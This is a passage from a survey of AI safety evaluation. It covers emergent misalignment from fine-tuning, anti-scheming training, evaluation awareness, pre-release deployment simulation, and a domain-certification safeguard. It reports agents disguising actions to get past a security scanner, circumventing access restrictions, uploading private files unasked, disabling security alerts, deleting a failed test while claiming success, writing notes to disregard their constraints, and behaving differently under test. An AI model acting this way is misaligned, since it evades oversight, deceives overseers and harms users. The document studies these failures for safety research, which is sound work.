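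In the oddest example, Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also rejected 2+5=7 in all 20 tries for both "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is this true: 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". A tester who used only that last phrasing would have missed the error. Murray and colleagues could see no pattern in which phrasings caused it.

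Most of these failures are only annoying, but ignoring a user in distress is a safety failure, and the same mechanism could presumably make refusals depend on a feature that some harmful requests lack. In Tülu 3, models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned these links, and later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that its models receive in use, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them. Tests without system prompts may therefore overstate the problem for products that always include them.

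### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour far beyond the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model then answered questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The share was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

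The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The model fine-tuned on this data did not become misaligned. The flaws in the code therefore cannot by themselves have caused the misalignment seen with the original data, and it also mattered whether writing the code betrayed the user.

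Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused most such requests, but it gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions than the other model did. It could easily have passed a safety test that counts only refusals.

Training on things other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned elsewhere. When the prompt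 said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This closely matches the control in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of character the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a careless or malicious one is more likely than a helpful assistant to leave security holes in code without mentioning them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) provides some support for this. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active in the misaligned models, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

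A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic can learn to give bad advice on that topic alone. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained such a model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), but only by penalising any change in its answers on other topics. In this case, the inductive bias favoured the general solution, which fitted the data better for the same amount of change to the model's weights. When they dropped the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

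The experiments are limited evidence about commercial models. Betley and colleagues used only bad examples, whereas real post-training mixes many kinds of examples, most of them good. Even the affected models gave aligned answers most of the time, and how often they did so depended on the questions and the answer format. The experiments show that a narrow dataset can have this effect, but not how often it happens by accident.

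Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated topics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, fine-tuned on the former German names of cities that are no longer in Germany, behaved as if it were in early twentieth-century Germany.

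The most worrying dataset consisted of 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless and none identified him on its own, but a model fine-tuned on all of them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone who checked the examples one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them.

The bird names are another case of underspecification, because they fit both "write as a nineteenth-century author" and "write as a modern assistant, except about birds". The model presumably adopts whichever rule is easier to reach from what it learned in pretraining, and nineteenth-century authors are much more common in pretraining data than modern assistants that write differently only about birds.

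### Safety training that spreads

The same tendency can also help developers. Deliberative alignment teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training tasks and contained more than 180 environments.

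After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Such a large improvement on unfamiliar tasks would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised how to behave in the training environments. A rate of 0.4% is still one case in 250, but it does not directly predict the rate in ordinary use, because the tests were built to give the model a reason to misbehave. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it beforehand, although a further search still found misbehaviour.

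The result is hard to interpret mainly because of evaluation awareness. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. For recognition to explain all of the improvement, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests and behave perfectly in those, while acting as before in the rest. That rate seems too high, but recognition could still explain a good part of the improvement, and the researchers say they cannot rule this out.

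A more surprising kind of transfer starts from data that is mostly not about safety. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 72,000 trick questions adapted from a Chinese internet forum, such as whether a person can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. They thought a model that learns to spot misleading questions might also notice a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request.

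Each model learned from a copy of itself that received notes explaining the trick. The model received only the question and wrote its own answer, and training then moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the copy. Some versions then went through ordinary safety fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, half of them harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones. None of these examples contained disguised attacks, so this stage gave the models no training on the attacks used in the tests.

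The table averages the results over the three models and, for unsafe answers, over three sets of safety tests.

| Training | Unsafe or controversial answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.0% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 53.3% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 41.4% | 8.5% |

On average, the trick questions reduced unsafe answers about as much as the safety examples did, and made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. There were over 14 times as many trick questions, so they were not more effective per example. Training on the trick questions first and then on the safety examples worked better than using the safety examples alone in all nine combinations of model and test. The trick questions helped less with a much stronger method of safety training. The average rate of unsafe answers fell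 only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and two of the nine combinations got worse, one of them by more than six points.

Judging by the models' written reasoning, the researchers' explanation of why this worked is only partly right. After safety fine-tuning, models that had practised on trick questions were hardly better at identifying the real aim of a disguised request, but they were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. The practice seems to have mainly helped the models act on what they had already noticed.

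A simpler explanation may be that some of the trick questions taught safe behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues classified 681 of them, just under 1%, as safety-related and did not repeat the training without those 681. Since 220 examples had an effect on Tülu 3, this many could be enough to matter. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

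### Predicting the direction of transfer

Broad transfer can thus make a model safer or less safe, and developers would like to know which before training it. Intuition has been a poor guide. The explanations that now make the insecure-code result seem natural came after it, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention that experts surveyed before the result became public found such an outcome highly unexpected.

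Wang and colleagues offer a theorem about when practice on trick questions should help. In simplified notation, the amount by which a disguise changes the model's internal representation of a request is at most

ρ(e cos α + L sin α).

Here ρ is the size of the change in wording or framing, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of change the model practised on. The quantity e is small if the model has learned to solve its trick questions, and L measures its sensitivity to changes it never practised on. If the change resembles the practised ones, α is near zero and good training keeps the representation stable, but if α is near 90 degrees, training gives no guarantee of stability. Wang and colleagues measured none of these quantities in their models, and they present the theorem as a qualitative explanation. The theorem also assumes that the representation responds linearly to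 the wording.

Statistical prediction works better once a model is finished. When Zhang and colleagues hid one language's results and predicted them from the other nine, their formula gave a safe result a higher score than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. For an unseen family of models, it did slightly worse than looking up how often other models had failed on the same request in the same language. Testers can use such predictions to decide where to look first, but the predictions depend on results from finished models, so they cannot show how training on a new dataset will affect a model.

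Fine-tuning a small model first is a more practical way to test a dataset in advance. This may reveal the direction of an effect, since emergent misalignment appears in very small models and Tülu 3 learned the same accidental links at three model sizes. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Murray and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict which links reinforcement learning strengthens and which it weakens, but did not find one.

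*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's traits. They found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Before any training, they compared the answers in a dataset with the model's own answers and measured how far the two differed along each direction. Datasets with a larger difference tended to produce a larger change in the trait, and the method could also flag individual examples.

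This works only for traits someone has thought to measure. A developer who checked the bird names for malice would presumably have found none, and would have had little reason to ask the trained model which inventions were new.

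## Evidence from deployed systems

Benchmarks and fine-tuning experiments use inputs that researchers chose, while a safety guarantee has to cover the inputs people actually send, in their real proportions. Developers can watch a new model handle those inputs once it is deployed, but by then any failures have already reached users. OpenAI now tries to get some of this evidence before release by replaying old conversations through the new model.

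### Replaying old conversations through a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders, which are models with fixed instructions, count the known kinds. The forecast is the share of answers that a grader flags. After release, the team runs the same graders on a sample of the new model's real answers and compares the two rates.

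The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covers the reasoning versions of four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracks for GPT-5.4, 11 concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective, but the team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set, although people were already using the model by then.

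### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 answers. Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
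| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI builds from real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

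Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a 0% failure rate on the test, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

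The simulation also forecasts how often behaviours occur. Over 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. Part of that correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common.

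A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The results therefore did not support the study's primary hypothesis that simulation beats this baseline (p = 0.66).

The average score mostly reflects common behaviours, because the scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count. If we exclude fabricated facts, the simulation does better on average. In that category, Williams and colleagues had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look much worse than it was. They corrected the error and reported that the correction hurt their own method.

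The simulation was closer than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about changes this large before a release, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them.

The forecast was worst for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. The forecast implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. A developer who stopped working on the problem because of the forecast would have made a bad decision.

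### Why the forecasts missed

A replay can go wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on both the old conversations with GPT-5.2 and the conversations that GPT-5.4's users started after its release.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the inputs are right, so any difference from its real failure rate comes from the environment or chance. When it replays both sets of conversations in the same environment, any difference between the two replays comes from the conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

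The team suspects that the main fault was generating answers with different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because the results of a web search or a command depend on changing conditions outside the conversation.

This result is encouraging for forecasts of this kind. Distribution shift between one GPT-5 model's users and the next one's caused limited error, and a better simulation could remove most of the remaining error. But the releases were a few months apart, and people used the models for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in capability. If a new model can work alone for a week, for example, people will give it tasks that don't appear in its predecessor's conversations.

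Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

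### Replaying work with tools

Williams and colleagues then tried the method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. They had another language model simulate the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

To make its responses realistic, this simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and judged which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it.

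The improvement is impressive, but it shows only that GPT-5.4 could not spot the difference. The team had also tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, and a later model may notice things that GPT-5.4 missed. The sample included only sessions for which the full state of the code was available. A task spanning several systems would be harder to reconstruct and probably more unusual.

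### Traffic and failures outside the sample

The ChatGPT study excludes employees, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API. Some of these omissions probably matter for rare inputs, because a person with a sensitive request may well choose a temporary chat, and outside developers use the API to put models into settings that OpenAI never planned for.

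OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure at that rate would have happened 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as the importance-sampling methods do, but this would not help if none of the old conversations led to the failure.

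New behaviour is harder to find than behaviour that has its own grader. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misalignment. It concluded that no such type had a true rate above 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower for the same sample, but it assumes that the audit would notice even a single occurrence. The team assumed that its audit would notice a new behaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples, and it allowed for up to ten new types at once.

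The limit also assumes, with little evidence, that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more examples. The audit did find calculator hacking when the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, where the behaviour first appeared. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final answer for about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

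The old conversations predicted actual rates better than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates and 95% of predictions within a factor of 11 of the truth. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the models originally in those conversations did not do this. A model's quirks can therefore appear even in conversations that are two or three years old.

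For the six categories most closely tied to tool use, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contained almost nothing resembling a long task. Hiding the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see, from the grader made less difference. The average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error grew much larger for models that conceal their uncertainty.

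Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found anything wrong with their answers in ordinary chats. Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, gave almost the same order for the 11 models in both rankings. This may be because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs rare and serious cases. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right. They repeated the ranking with another judge and got nearly the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so the check does not rule out a bias towards OpenAI's models.

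Outsiders are starting to gain access to real agent sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, a non-profit research lab, using a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These rates are per session, and a session can involve many actions, so they are not directly comparable to OpenAI's rates per answer.

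### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Safety tests and ordinary use have different input distributions, and a model that can tell them apart may behave differently in each. A model that respects warnings only during tests would get the same test results as one that always respects them, so only their behaviour in ordinary use could distinguish them.

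Researchers at the MATS training programme and Apollo Research published an early measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models tended to label too many transcripts as tests.

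Williams and colleagues measured the gap with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished transcript came from a test. They also searched the tested model's reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
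|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts across all six groups of tests, including two private ones that the table omits. It misclassified 5.4% of real conversations, apparently in large part because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

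These figures imply a total variation distance of at least 93.5% between the two distributions, because the transcripts that the copy classifies as tests have a probability of at least 98.9% in testing and only 5.4% in use. The general bound for a shifted distribution adds this distance to the failure rate in the tests. The bound therefore allows a model that passed every test to fail in more than nine out of ten real conversations. Nobody expects a failure rate that high, but this expectation rests on a belief about how models generalise, which the test results alone do not establish.

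Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the AIME transcripts as tests, yet its reasoning while solving those problems never mentioned an alignment test. It seems to have identified the transcripts from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

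The match between simulated and real conversations may be weaker for a new model. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had originally taken part in. A new model continues conversations whose earlier answers came from its predecessor, and it might detect the change in style.

### What a model thinks the test rewards

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models on a test of whether agents respect warnings and on similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they know someone is watching. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning included references to being in a test in 57.0%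 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Many models misidentified the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

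An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the right objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The test cases only approximately match the real cases, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

The effect may be the opposite for a newer Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result than it first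 appears, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

The size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the test, so a developer cannot correct a test score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model's internal sense of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), the company's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, so even the 43% may be too low.

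### Failures in long internal use

Case reports can reveal behaviour that rates miss because nobody had thought to count it, but they establish the cause less often than experiments do. A model may act badly because the situation is unlike anything in its training, because training rewarded that kind of action, or because the people who set up the task gave it conflicting instructions or a faulty safeguard. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the training rewarded and to repeat the case with one thing changed, but published reports seldom include that information or such a test.

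OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees monitored access to it, but withdrew access after seeing kinds of misbehaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached these restrictions.

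A faulty set-up clearly contributed, since the model had two incompatible instructions and the barrier had a weakness. But the conflicting instructions do not explain why the model spent an hour getting round the barrier. Training for persistence is the natural explanation, because OpenAI had built the model to keep trying on hard problems, and it may have treated the barrier as another obstacle. The situation may also have been unfamiliar to the model. OpenAI does not report what the model would have done with consistent instructions, or how training had rewarded similar behaviour, so the case doesn't show how much each cause mattered.

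In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised its actions to get past the scanner, and openly disclosed this both to the user and in its reasoning. It cannot have mistaken the scanner for an accident, and the account includes no conflicting instructions. The most likely explanation seems to be an incentive to finish the task by any means.

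An experiment at Anthropic shows that training can produce such an incentive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that a Claude model trained on badly designed graded tasks learned to cheat on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's model had trained on similar tasks.

The best evidence that unfamiliarity played some part comes from one of the repairs. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. We would expect this improvement if long tasks had been rare in the training data, but also if remembering over long stretches is simply hard and practice helps.

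Longer tasks also produce more failures because they contain more actions, even if everything in them is familiar. To show that the model behaved worse late in a task, OpenAI would have to publish the failure rate per action at different stages.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and built a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out first. Whether it was low severity depends on whether one judges the command by what it would have done or by what happened.

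By July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention. Without the number of tasks in that period, we cannot use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz regards the incidents as the most classic failure of alignment, in which a system pursues its goal in ways its user obviously would not want, and he thinks that fixing cases one at a time lets the underlying problem grow. The published evidence cannot settle whether he is right about this, because the replays used the same kinds of task that had gone wrong before.

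### The September 2026 reports

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. It found all six cases during training or evaluation, so they are evidence of what its models can do rather than of how often users encounter such behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes two of the cases.

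In the first case, an unreleased research model wrote jailbreak-like instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. Such text is common on the internet, so the model had probably seen plenty of it in pretraining. But the model may have been unfamiliar with finding it in its own notes, where it might treat the text as an instruction. Reinforcement learning could also have favoured writing these notes if runs that contained them scored higher. A faulty set-up is possible, though nothing in the account suggests one. The account does not include the training records that might show which of the other two explanations is correct.

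The other case involved an agent that uploaded files to the internet, without asking the user, to obtain a browser citation. This looks like a shortcut to a required output. If the task or the training rewarded answers with a web citation, and the only source was a private file, putting the file online would create something to cite. The fault could lie with a reward that counted citations without checking their source, or with a task that required a citation when no legitimate one existed. An agent that had rarely had to cite a private file might also have failed to recognize the problem with making it public.

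OpenAI has separately disclosed a case that looks more like a mistake of generalisation. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. Reading "don't send messages" that broadly is harmless in most of the situations a model learns from, but it was not harmless here. However, if the alerts went out through the same service as ordinary messages, the set-up made the mistake easier to make, and a clearer instruction might have prevented it.

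Case reports cannot provide a failure rate, because the company decides what to look for and what to publish. Ten days before the September reports, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged not disclosing an earlier episode, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The new framework should make such omissions less likely, but it remains internal and voluntary, as an analyst quoted by ABC News noted.

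### Fixed tests, observation and auditing together

In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, OpenAI describes how it combines fixed tests and auditor agents with observation during training and use. This observation covers a wider range of tasks than the tests do.

Each approach can inform the others. An audit that exposes a gap leads to a new fixed test, and OpenAI also checks whether its safeguards would catch the failures its auditors provoke. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment at successive stages and may change or pause a training run in response. These counts could eventually help identify what causes a behaviour, because they can show it emerging while the rewards are still on record.

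The article describes several weaknesses. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action also prevent anyone from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers use models differently from its customers, so findings from internal use may not carry over. Simulated deployment did very well on evaluation awareness in June, but inconsistent tool responses can still reveal the simulation, and newer models are better at spotting them. OpenAI also notes that models that scored better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use, so a test that gets the rate wrong can still help compare models.

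OpenAI argues that the three approaches together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. This is reasonable if their mistakes are independent, but they share some weaknesses. All three depend on models or people to recognise a bad action, and they often rely on the tested model's written reasoning to detect deception. If a future model's reasoning became less readable, all three could get worse at once. The article gives no method for turning the combined evidence into a failure rate. All three approaches could still miss a new kind of failure if ordinary traffic rarely triggers it and the auditors don't think to test for it.

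Outsiders may soon be able to judge part of OpenAI's internal testing. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks to study how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. The review covers the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

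## Guarantees that do not depend on how the model extrapolates

Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues depend on quantities nobody can measure for a frontier model, and a test certifies only the distribution its inputs came from. Developers can avoid both problems by guaranteeing something about the software around the model. The airline assistant that can send only forty approved messages is a simple example. Other methods allow free text but block answers outside a permitted domain, or try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and withhold an answer.

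### Keeping answers within a domain

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called VALID for assistants with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. A large general model, L, writes the answers. A much smaller guide model, G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, computes the probability of each finished answer. G doesn't see the user's prompt, so an attacker can influence it only through the answer.

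When L has written an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give it. The answer goes to the user only if

log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k is a limit that the developer chooses. Otherwise L tries again, and after T rejected answers the system declines to reply. An answer passes if G finds it nearly as plausible as L does, allowing for its length. It fails if L is confident in words that hardly ever appear in the domain.

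To derive the guarantee, take any prompt and any one answer y. On a single try, L produces this answer with probability L(y|x). If that probability is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), the system rejects the answer and the user never sees it. If it is smaller, the answer gets through, but with a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Allowing up to T tries multiplies the chance by at most T, so the whole system, M, satisfies

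M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. A jailbreak that made L certain to give a forbidden answer would raise the ratio and get the answer rejected.

Suppose k = 3 and T = 1, so the system accepts an output only if L's probability is at most 8 times G's per token on average. L writes a 20-token plan for tax fraud and gives each token a probability of 0.5, while G, trained only on medical text, gives each token 0.01. The ratio is 50 per token, so the system rejects the plan. For any prompt, the chance that a user receives this exact plan is at most (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−22. If L gives each token of a medical answer 0.5 and G gives each 0.2, the ratio is 2.5 and the answer passes. The bound for that answer is above 1, so it has no effect, as intended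 for a permitted answer.

In the medical experiment, L was Llama 3 8B, and G had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden answers were answers to general-knowledge questions on other subjects. To keep the bound at or below one in 100,000 for every forbidden answer in the test set, the system had to reject 15% of good medical answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%. A small minority of forbidden answers seems to cause much of these losses. When the system rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the forbidden ones had bounds below one in ten billion.

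The bound applies to each exact answer separately. For a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about one in a billion. That limit is about right if only one answer is forbidden. If 1,000 answers are forbidden, the chance of getting one of them could be a thousand times higher, which would allow about 300 forbidden responses a year.

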